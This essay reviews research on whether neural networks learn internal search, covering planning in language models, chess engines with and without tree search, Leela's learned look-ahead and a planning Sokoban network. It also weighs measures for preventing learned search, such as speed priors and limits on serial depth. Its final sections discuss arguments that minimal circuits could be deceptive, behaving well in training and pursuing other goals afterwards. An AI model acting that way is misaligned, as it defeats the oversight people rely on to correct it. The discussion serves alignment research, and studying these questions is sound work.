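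Other models can do the same task without planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. It ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word, so it had improvised until then. On short programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, and could switch between the two from one token to the next. In one problem, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. Features for the number that selects the second item influenced the model's choice of punctuation well before it wrote that number. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test.

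How common this is depends on the test. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) examined 23 openly available models and concluded that all of them plan, even those with only 1 billion weights. Changing a model's activations at a single position near the end of a couplet's first line usually made it switch to the intended rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it.

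The choice of position probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that looks back at "fright" to find a rhyme will change its rhyme if someone alters its activations there, even if it has planned nothing. This doesn't explain everything, because when Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word and had the models fill in the word, the models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. The second line must therefore have been leading up to that rhyme to some extent.

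Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights on much shorter plans. One task was to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records, where the model must write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and its performance fell when they switched off the features for the coming word. In couplets, even the largest model mostly planned the rhyme without choosing earlier words to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme in advance, but the words the model then wrote before it didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

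None of this is clearly search. Haiku comes closest, since it had two candidate words active at once and ended the line with one of them. But the experiment doesn't show that it worked out a line for each and judged which was better. Hanna and Ameisen also found that the mechanism for "an" differs from the one for couplets. They conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks that matter most to the training score. This is more like a growing collection of heuristics than the general-purpose search Wentworth expected varied training to produce. However, all of these models are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, and planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family.

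The experiments are also a poor way to estimate how much a ban would reduce performance. Suppressing a feature damages a network that has learned to rely on it, but a network that never had the feature might have learned another way to write the same program.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual method of pretraining does little to encourage planning. While a model learns to predict text, it is always given the correct previous words, even if it would have predicted different ones. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", and the model continues from that. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own words and gets a lower score when they lead to a poor result. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning to make models better at long tasks, so they may be increasing the pressure to plan in the systems they most want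 to sell.

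## How close do networks that answer in one pass come to search?

Researchers can measure the value of search more directly in games than in experiments on language models, because they can run the same trained network with and without a tree search and measure how much worse it plays without the search.

### Ratings and scores

The Elo system, which comes from tournament chess, gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game is

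1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points means about 64% of the points, 200 means 76%, 400 means 91% and 600 means 97%.

Only the differences between players' ratings matter. Jones (2021) notes in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that adding a constant to everyone's rating changes no prediction. He also warns that ratings can be uninformative in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one other and loses to the third. A rating therefore means little outside the group of players whose games produced it.

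### Learning from a search engine's answers

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how much of a strong chess engine's search they could train into a network. They built a dataset called ChessBench from 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess. For each legal move in every position, the engine Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. Producing all 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

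Transformers with up to 270 million weights were then trained to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play a game, a program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times per position, and plays the move with the highest prediction. This is amortization on a very large scale, since Stockfish did the searching beforehand. The network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it wasn't just relying on memorized positions.

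Scoring every legal move and playing the best one is still search in the narrow sense, although it looks only one move ahead and programmers wrote the loop. A stricter test is to run the network once and play the move it rates most probable. Ruoss and colleagues tried both methods with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. Below, "policy only" means the single pass, and "value only" means comparing the position after each legal move.

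| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's largest network (270 million weights) | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

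Leela with tree search is rated 566 points above its policy network alone, so it should take about 96% of the points in a match between them. It should take about 93% against the version that compares positions one move ahead. The corresponding figures for AlphaZero are 98% and 94%. DeepMind's network should take about 9% of the points against the Stockfish setting used to train it.

The gap looks much smaller in puzzle scores than in ratings. DeepMind's network solved almost exactly as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, but AlphaZero is rated 171 points higher, which implies an expected score of 73% against the network. Players have dozens of chances to make a serious mistake in each game, so a small difference in reliability can decide a large share of games.

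The same network earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. This is higher than Leela's 2858 but doesn't show that the network had caught up with search, because the two ratings are on different scales. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the scale of their tournament using the network's rating against other programs on Lichess, which was 2299. They suggest several reasons why it was lower than the rating against people. People tend to resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil a won game. People on Lichess also rarely play programs, so ratings in the two groups may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

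The network had difficulty with won games. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could start on one way of winning and switch to another on the next turn, without making progress. For games on Lichess, the researchers added a rule to consult Stockfish in such positions, so even this player had a little help from search.

### What a single pass can do in 2026

Single-pass networks have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer whose design reflects how pieces move around the board, trained on games that Leela played against itself using search. With one pass per move, it has a rating of 2374 on the same scale and needs 7.6 billion operations, compared with 427 billion for DeepMind's largest network. If it instead evaluates the position after every legal move, its rating rises to 2466, but it needs about 20 times as much computation.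 The 92-point gain corresponds to an expected score of about 63% against the single-pass version.

A better network also helps competitors who use search. When Monroe and colleagues put their network into the full Leela engine, the engine was rated more than 100 points higher than with an older network. Without search, the new network was 278 points ahead of the older one. Better networks may therefore narrow the gap between playing with and without search, though this comparison is imperfect because very strong engines often draw, which keeps their ratings close together.

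The tree search also uses far more computation, roughly 400 passes for 400 simulations. A developer could use some of that computation to run a larger network instead. In ChessBench, increasing the network from 9 million weights to 270 million took about 30 times as much computation per move and raised the rating by 274 points, or about 185 points for each tenfold increase in computation. Leela's search added about 218 points for each tenfold increase. These are rough figures from different networks, and a larger network also takes more computation to train. Still, they suggest that a good part of search's advantage in chess comes from using more computation, and that a developer who couldn't use search might recover some of that advantage with a larger network.

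A developer can also train a network specifically to play without search. Leela's training teaches the network to imitate the moves a tree search prefers, but a risky move may be right only if the player will search again next turn. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) took a network of this kind and trained it further on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%. Its playing strength rose by at most 16.6 points, but this was the best result among many settings, so part of it may be luck.

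A version trained only on puzzle solutions solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, more than any other version, but its rating was about 260 points lower than the original's, and it took only about 22% of the points in 1,000 games against the original. A developer who judged the effect of a ban by performance on selected hard problems could be badly misled.

The original network's mistakes also show where search would help. It solved 99.9% of positions with a forced checkmate in one move, 92.6% of mates in three, 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five. A longer mate gives it more chances to go wrong, but that explains only part of the decline. After a correct first move in a mate in five, the network faces a mate in four. If those positions are about as hard as those in the mate-in-four test, it found the first move only about 75% of the time.

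The extra training mostly helped when the original network had already come close to the answer. In 71% of the positions that network had got wrong, the winning move was its second choice, and these errors were easier to fix. The training fixed none of the errors in the 390 positions where the original network had given the winning move a probability below 5%. A tree search can do more in the hardest cases because it eventually tries moves that the network rated poorly.

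### Exchanging search for training

Jones measured how much extra training a network needs to make up for having less search. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid, each trying to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He then varied the size of their tree search from 1 to 512 positions when they played on the largest board.

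Every tenfold increase in training computation allowed the search to be cut by a factor of about 15 with no loss of strength. Replacing a search of 64 positions with a single one would therefore take about 34 times as much training. This may still reduce total computation, because training happens once and search happens at every move. If the original training took as much computation as a million moves with search, and the network stayed the same size, the computation saved would match the extra training after about 34 million moves. A company with many customers might reach that number quickly, but a laboratory that wants to answer a few very hard questions might never reach it.

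Jones had expected search to have a greater advantage, because search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve moves in every position. But 9×9 Hex is small enough that a single graphics card could train a network to play it perfectly in about three hours. On the boards he tested, each extra row and column multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven, so search may help much more in a large game. On a 13×13 board, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a trained policy with search won between 81.1% and 99.6% of games against the same policy without search, a lead of roughly 250 to 960 Elo points.

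Jones's networks trained on games they had played with a tree search, and the chess networks also learned from players that search. A ban on search that applied only when the system was in use would allow this training. But the training depends on having a search that produces good answers to copy, and nobody has an equivalent of Stockfish for writing a business plan or choosing a research project.

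### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

So far, "without search" has meant without a tree search outside the network. Nobody prevented these networks from learning to search internally, and there is now fairly good evidence that Leela's network learned at least part of a search.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it has computed about a particular square. The paper used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because those were the most likely to require looking ahead.

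For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on the changed board and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original board. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, the activations for that square must have mattered. In a middle layer, one of the most important squares was the one where the player's piece would land on the player's next turn, after the opponent's reply. Copying activations there reduced the odds of the right move enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the squares that differed between the two boards, the most influential remaining square in each puzzle had a smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

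Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect at least as large as lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%. A simple probe could predict the later move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

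Search requires comparing alternatives, so looking ahead along one line of play isn't enough. Later studies come closer to showing a comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one possible sequence. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined a newer Leela network and found largely separate pathways working in parallel on different candidate moves. In one position, the network gave a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that was immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. The study traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that gave too much weight to defence. The network does seem to develop several options before selecting one, though this falls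 short of the full tree search that programmers put around it.

Leela's network also doesn't always play the right move when it finds it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move and a later layer replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, and the tests for look-ahead gave broadly the same results on them as on the puzzles the network solved. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved sacrificing material, and the network usually chose a quieter move.

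Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe play, which usually helped but was wrong in these positions. They adjusted its activations near the end to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed. The network's training objective didn't cause the failures, since the search that produces Leela's training targets gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average when run on the forgotten puzzles.

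The last layer, where many of the overrides occur, raises the network's rating from 1670 to 2268. Its final preferences are therefore mostly sound, even though they sometimes discard a correct calculation. Some of the strength that a tree search adds may come from recovering answers the network had already found. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. A simple program that compared those two estimates would have corrected the mistake.

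This makes the chess ratings harder to interpret. The network that Sandmann and colleagues rated at 2268 looks ahead, and it is very close in strength to the policy-only Leela in the DeepMind table. Its rating therefore doesn't show how strong a network would be if it used only heuristics.

### Planning in a puzzle with few shortcuts

Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle on which Lehnert and colleagues tested Searchformer, is a good place to look for learned search because it has fewer useful general rules than chess, which has many, such as controlling the centre and protecting the king. Theorists believe that deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution is extremely hard in general.

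*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a small recurrent network plays Sokoban. Its developers trained it by trial and error and didn't give it a planner. The network runs the same three layers three times before each move and keeps some of its activations for the next move, so it has more time to compute than in an ordinary single pass. It plays about as well as agents with built-in planning.

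The network stores its plan in an unusually readable form. Some sets of activations form maps of the board, one for each direction of movement, and a high value on a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network starts with short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets, and extends them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. When a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can take its place. If two routes for a box remain, the stronger one suppresses the other.

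To test whether the network relied on these maps, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the maps had stored from earlier moves. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the network's other activations. They also used their understanding of the mechanism to get the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, to solve a 40×40 puzzle. They did this by multiplying the strength of the connections that lengthen paths by 1.4.

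This is a much clearer example of learned search than anything yet found in a language model. The network generates partial plans, rejects those that fail and chooses between the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, the kind Hubinger and colleagues had predicted. Its internal objective differs slightly from the training objective. Training applied a small penalty for every step, but the network's stored values don't depend on a path's length. It tends to choose short paths only because they connect first, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take a longer one.

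The result supports the expectation that training will produce search where a task offers few shortcuts. It also suggests that a ban would hurt performance on such tasks, since the network did much worse without its stored plans. The fall of 57.6% probably overstates the harm from a ban, though, because the network had learned to rely on what the researchers erased.

### Training look-ahead into the network

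It would be more useful to compare two similar networks, only one of which was encouraged to look ahead during training. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this in chess. One network, an ordinary policy, learned to predict Stockfish's move from a position. The other, DiffuSearch, learned to predict that move together with the next few moves and the positions they would lead to. Both used the same transformer design, with eight layers and about 7 million weights.

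DiffuSearch produces its answer by diffusion, which starts from noise and repeatedly revises the whole sequence. It can therefore change the first move based on what it predicts will come later. It takes 20 rounds of revision, so it isn't a single-pass network.

| Player | Rating after 10,000 training games | Rating after 100,000 training games |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, one pass | 1075 | 1467 |
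| Ordinary policy with 100 search simulations | 1186 | 1469 |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 |

With the larger dataset, DiffuSearch is 528 points ahead of the ordinary policy and should score about 95% against it. This is a very large lead for a network of the same size, but it was 653 points with the smaller dataset. With only two dataset sizes, it is hard to say whether the lead would keep shrinking with more training. All of these players are also much weaker than the leading chess networks.

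The programmed tree search added surprisingly little here, only 2 points with the larger dataset, while a search of 400 simulations added 566 to Leela. Ye and colleagues think that errors in the network's judgment of positions accumulated during the search. That network was weak, reaching only 1078 when it chose moves by itself. This fits the earlier objection that search helps only a player that can tell good outcomes from bad ones. It also means that the value of a search procedure can depend heavily on the quality of its network.

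It isn't clear how much of DiffuSearch's lead comes from searching. In one test, it was trained on 10,000 games with random future moves, but with the positions those moves would actually lead to. It still chose Stockfish's move 39.5% of the time, compared with 41.3% when trained on good future moves and 22.1% for the ordinary policy. When the future positions were random as well, the benefit nearly disappeared. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from learning how moves change the board, which a ban on search might still allow. DiffuSearch also learned to predict one good continuation, which doesn't require comparing several.

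### What the ratings leave unmeasured

In chess, Leela's policy network was 566 rating points weaker without its tree search, and it could still look ahead internally. Under a total ban, a developer would have to remove both and would lose roughly 566 points or more, assuming that the internal look-ahead was helping and that the developer didn't make up for the loss with more training or a larger network.

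These results don't usefully limit estimates of how much performance would be lost by banning only learned search. If the network has to play unaided, the loss could be anything from a few points to most of what it can do in a single pass. If programmers can still add a tree search, the loss might be smaller because the learned search and the tree search partly overlap, but nobody has measured that either.

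In the missing experiment, researchers would train two groups of networks with the same design, size, data and amount of computation, but keep one group from learning to search. They would then check both groups for learned search with the methods used on Leela and the Sokoban network, and play them against each other with and without a tree search. The matches without a tree search would measure how much learned search helps an unaided network, and the others would show how much of that help a programmed search can replace. Ideally, the researchers would repeat this in games with different numbers of shortcuts, since a result from chess may not carry over to Sokoban.

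The restricted group is hard to produce. Removing look-ahead after training would probably overstate the loss, as in Sokoban, and a test may miss look-ahead because it checks the wrong place. Limiting the number of layers is a possible substitute because it limits how many steps a search could take, but it also makes other calculations harder. Ruoss and colleagues tried several depths while keeping the number of weights the same. Networks with 2 layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, those with 4 solved 40.5%, those with 8 solved 79.5% and those with 16 solved 81.3%, while 32 layers did no better than 8. The higher scores at 8 and 16 layers suggest that more steps help, up to a point, but with the drop at 4 layers the results are too erratic to estimate even roughly how much performance a network would lose without learned search.

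## Can learned search be prevented, and what else is lost?

Nobody has a training method that removes search without affecting a network's other abilities. This would be a problem for a developer under a ban, and also for researchers training the restricted group for that missing experiment. The known methods take away something that search needs, such as memory or computing time. Other abilities need the same things, so the loss depends a lot on which method a developer uses to comply.

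### Narrower tasks and smaller networks

One approach suggested by the toy model of varied tasks is to train each network on only a few kinds of task, as in Drexler's proposal for separate services. This makes search less useful but doesn't rule it out. The Sokoban network learned to search even though it was trained on a single kind of puzzle. A developer would therefore have to pick narrow tasks that also have good shortcuts.

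Hubinger and colleagues think a network is also more likely to learn search if its task involves people. People often choose by comparing options, so a network that predicts their behaviour may need some way of representing such comparisons, and it could use the same machinery to choose its own outputs. This hypothesis has no experimental support. If it is right, a developer who wanted to avoid learned search could still train a network to control a furnace, but probably not a language model, because a model of people helps a network predict anything people have produced, including nearly all text.

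Making the network smaller has less predictable effects. A small network can represent fewer algorithms, and a small enough one can't represent a search. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that a size limit also favours compressed policies, such as search, because training has to get as much performance as possible out of each weight. Networks of intermediate size may have room for a search but not for the long list of answers that could replace it. The regression experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues are consistent with this, since wider networks relied more on remembered tasks and less on the general method than narrower ones did.

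A smaller network also has less room for facts and rarely used skills. This is a problem for a developer whose networks can't search, because those networks already have to store more.

### No memory between steps

Memory makes learned search easier, so a developer could make the network start each input with no memory of earlier ones. This would have badly hurt the Sokoban network, which kept its plans from one move to the next. But it wouldn't stop a search that fits into a single forward pass. Leela's policy network looks ahead even though it carries no plan over from its previous move.

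Written reasoning is a form of memory for a language model, so a strict version of this rule would forbid it. Without it, the model could no longer do long division or search, and could hardly do a programming task that takes a person all day.

A milder rule would let the model keep notes during a task and erase them afterwards. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) recommends avoiding memory that lasts from one training episode to the next, because a network with such memory can spread a long computation over many episodes, so that a penalty on running time has little effect. The milder rule would mainly exclude assistants that learn about their users and agents that build on last week's work, but it would still allow plenty of search within a task.

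### Less serial depth

Another option is to limit a network's opaque serial depth, the number of steps it can perform in a row without writing anything down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) provide software that calculates an upper bound on this depth for any neural network. They used it to show that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, probably have less depth than models that use every part for every token. Developers already like mixture-of-experts designs because they save computation, so a modest limit on depth might not restrict developers much.

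Redwood Research's version of the measure makes a rule easier to enforce. An inspector can calculate it before training begins, from the network's design, the training recipe and how the developer intends to run the system, without having to recognise a search inside the finished network. The measure allows all the normal forms of later training, including reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether such training has made the model's text less informative.

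The result also depends heavily on which intermediate steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma is a language model that drafts a stretch of text and then repeatedly revises the whole draft. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that if nobody can interpret the drafts, 48 rounds of revision give the model roughly 48 times the depth of a comparable ordinary model. It usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which reduces that figure to about a third. If people can interpret the drafts, its depth is at most 23,571 steps, 11% more than the ordinary model's 21,235. A limit of 25,000 steps would therefore allow DiffusionGemma only if its drafts count as readable.

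A limit on depth makes it hard to examine candidates one after another, but a network can also examine them in parallel. Small transformers that have learned to find paths through a graph search outward from every point at once, and each layer extends the set of points found to be reachable. If every layer doubles the distance covered, ten layers are enough for paths of 1,024 steps. This works less well when each candidate needs a complicated evaluation, because an ordinary transformer has to learn every repetition separately.

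Limiting depth would therefore probably still let a network run broad, shallow searches. It would also prevent any other long calculation the network does without writing out the steps, including those for arithmetic and multi-hop questions. The model could still do these in writing, so it would mostly be slower and more expensive to use, but developers have commercial reasons to want more depth.

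### Why a penalty on time should favour stored answers

A developer could bias training toward solutions that run quickly instead of setting a hard limit. Many advocates of this speed bias call it a speed prior. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour amortization, in which training does the computation beforehand and stores the result as a heuristic.

Suppose that training prefers whichever solution has the lowest value of

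L + λT,

where L is the length of the solution's description in bits, T is the number of steps it takes to run, and λ is the weight the developer gives to speed. Say a search routine takes 1,000 bits to describe and 10,000 steps to run, while a table of 1,000 answers takes 20,000 bits and a lookup takes 10 steps. The table wins if λ is more than about 1.9. With a million answers, the table needs 20 million bits and a lookup takes 20 steps, so λ has to be more than about 2,000. The penalty needed to keep search out thus grows almost in proportion to the number of different answers, and is highest for the general-purpose systems in which a ban would matter most.

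A tree search guided by a trained policy can be used instead of a table. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* points out that such a search needs far fewer candidates than an unguided one, though training the policy takes a lot of effort. A moderate speed bias might therefore shrink the search and improve the heuristics before it eliminated search entirely. The essay suggests that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than working it out again, because a search also has to consider several wrong answers. It calls this a vague intuition and invites others to measure the exchange rate between storage and search.

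The penalty has no effect in an ordinary network, because every input takes the same amount of computation. The essay proposes a solution for networks that can run several times before each action. The developer starts with very few runs, trains the network, and adds a few more only if it performs badly. The procedure stops at the first acceptable result, so a search that needs more runs can't develop. But if the task really does need search, as Sokoban may, the developer will presumably keep adding runs until the network has enough to search.

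Even if speed bias keeps search out, the network may handle new situations worse. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Evan Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to predict how spheres bounce in a box. If spheres in the training data collide only with their near neighbours, the fastest solution checks only neighbouring pairs, and it breaks down completely once the spheres begin to mix. A preference for short descriptions would favour one rule that applies to any two spheres. Hubinger acknowledges that training data with enough mixing would fix this. But that fix only helps with situations the developer thought to include.

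Speed bias could also make any search that survives more dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a time penalty favours goals that are quick to evaluate, even if they match the training objective less well. They compare this with evolution. A child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts. A child who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that an injured toe slightly lowers their chance of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain takes much less computation, but a creature guided by pain and pleasure can end up doing things that don't spread its genes.

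### The objection from double descent

Hubinger's main evidence that speed bias would reduce competitiveness comes from double descent, which describes how a network's error on new data changes with its size. As networks get larger, the error first falls because they can represent more of the real pattern, then rises because they start to fit accidents in the training data. The error peaks around the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit every training example, and falls again in still larger networks.

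Curve fitting roughly illustrates why. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through ten noisy points in only one way, and that curve often swings wildly between them. A model with a thousand coefficients can fit the points in infinitely many ways, and a good training method tends to pick a smooth one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows the same pattern in a linear model and an image-recognition network, and traces its discovery to about three decades before deep learning researchers took it up.

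The objection follows if network size is a fair measure of speed. A larger network does more computation, so the fastest network that fits the data is the smallest one that does. That network sits right on the threshold, where performance on new data is worst, so a speed bias would lead a developer to about the least competitive choice available.

However, size is a poor measure of the relevant kind of speed. Experiments on double descent usually make networks wider without adding layers, and a commenter on Hubinger's essay argued that such networks all run at about the same speed because the operations within a layer can run in parallel. Hubinger had already allowed for something similar. Language models perform about equally well over a large range of width-to-depth ratios, so a developer can penalize depth quite heavily and compensate with width. A step-by-step search also needs depth.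 The double-descent objection therefore applies to a penalty on total computation but hardly at all to one on depth.

It is also doubtful that double descent describes today's large language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the effect generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. One possible reason is that common precautions against overfitting, such as stopping training early, remove the peak. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) also found no second descent in a small experiment on the works of Shakespeare, though it used a single very clean dataset, and noisy data tend to make the effect stronger. A leading language model also trains on so much varied text that it never comes close to predicting all of it perfectly, so it's hard to say what the threshold would be. Language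 models still perform worse as they get smaller, but the decline is gradual.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* replies to Hubinger that a moderate speed bias may partly offset its own competitive disadvantage. With a fixed amount of computation for training, a network that runs three times per action instead of four can train on a third more episodes. Every developer has a limited budget, which is already some reason to keep running time down. This is a convincing case for a small penalty on running time, but only for one that developers would choose anyway, and competitors who choose it haven't found that it keeps their networks from planning.

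Hubinger also finds reason for optimism in the human brain, which has a huge memory and does few steps in sequence, yet is extremely capable. This suggests that speed bias is compatible with high performance. But the brain is also Hubinger and colleagues' main example of a learned optimizer, so the same analogy suggests that speed bias doesn't prevent search. Hubinger concludes that more speed bias would probably make AI systems safer on balance, with a reasonable chance of making them less competitive, and doubts whether this is the right place to accept an alignment tax.

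### What the smallest circuit could contain

To study how far speed bias could go in principle, theorists have imagined training that always finds a minimal circuit, the smallest arrangement of logic gates that solves a given problem. There is no practical way to do this for a realistic task. But if even minimal circuits could contain a dangerous search, a milder preference for fast solutions would not guarantee that a trained system is free of one.

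Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asked whether a minimal circuit could be a daemon, his term for a circuit that does its task well only because doing so serves some other goal. He suspected it couldn't, because a daemon has to work out whether to do the task, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and assume the answer is yes. He thought this would be hard to prove because the daemon's reasoning might be so mixed up with the useful work that no efficient method could turn the circuit into the smaller one, even if the smaller one exists.

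In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that no minimal circuit can be a learned optimizer, whether "minimal" refers to the number of gates or to depth. This is stronger than Christiano's hope, which would allow a minimal circuit to search as long as it had no ulterior goal. If the conjecture is true, extreme speed bias removes learned search completely. They call the conjecture speculative and offer no proof.

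A fairly simple argument casts doubt on the conjecture but doesn't refute it. Suppose a problem has 100 yes-or-no inputs and a search solves it in a million steps. A complete table of answers would need about 10^30 entries, which is too many to store, while a circuit that imitates the search needs at most around 10^12 gates. But some direct method might need fewer gates than either, as elimination does for linear equations. Refuting the conjecture would require a problem for which search is provably the most compact method, and such proofs are notoriously difficult.

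Later in 2019, Hubinger published *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, about Christiano's hope. Hubinger calls a system deceptive, roughly, if it behaves well in training but pursues something else afterwards. The argument assumes that for some set of tasks, the minimal circuit first searches for a good policy and then runs it, much as a programmer might train a small network for each new job. It also assumes that the policy it finds is deceptive on at least one of those tasks. Hubinger then combines the set into a single task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. The combined task has the same minimal circuit, so there is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

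A search that finds a policy quickly may still find one that runs slowly, just as someone in a hurry to write a program will often write a slow one. Pressure on the outer circuit to be small therefore doesn't apply to whatever that circuit finds, and Hubinger leaves open how to extend it.

This argument is not evidence against the 2019 conjecture, because its first assumption, that some minimal circuits search, is false if the conjecture is true. Hubinger does offer a plausible example, the task of classifying images using a set of labelled ones supplied with each problem. The fastest method may well be some form of machine learning, since that is how people do this task.

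Commenters doubted how much the proof accomplishes. One noticed that it never uses the fact that the circuit searches, or any property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other feature of a circuit. The commenter concluded that whether a suitable set of tasks exists and whether a suitable single task exists are the same open problem, which would mean the proof adds little to its assumptions.

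Another commenter disputed the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the solution directly, but the fastest program would already contain it. Hubinger answered that for large enough sets of tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, it is hard to imagine anything much faster than gradient descent. The commenter dropped the idea of a giant table but still expected a collection of very good heuristics to be faster.

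Carauleanu (2021), in *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, adds that the penalty might affect the inner search after all, because gradient descent adjusts every part of a network, including any learning procedure inside it. In a comment there, Christiano warned against treating minimal circuits as the fastest programs. A program can store a huge table and read only the entry it needs, but a circuit has to include gates for the whole table. He thought a table would always be faster than learning if the system could skip the parts it didn't need. Penalizing only running time might therefore produce memorization where penalizing size would have produced search.

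### Recognizing search

None of these methods reliably prevents search, so a ban would also need a test for it. The first difficulty is setting a threshold. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats search as a matter of degree, where a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, and no particular number seems like the right cutoff. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use a working definition that requires an algorithm to consider many plans and pick the best by some criterion. That was good enough for studying a puzzle-solving network, but a regulator would have to decide whether comparing two moves counts as considering "many" plans.

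An inspector who settled this would still have to know what a candidate looks like inside a network. NicholasKees and janus explain why candidates might be hard to recognize. Chess masters remember real positions well because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units, and they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A network might likewise search over its own compressed concepts, and the more compressed these are, the harder they are to tell from noise. If the network instead searches by narrowing down constraints, it may never form a complete plan for an inspector to find. An inspector could also look for the goal instead of the candidates, since a search that can take on different goals should have a separate part that holds the current one. But nobody knows what form a learned goal would take.

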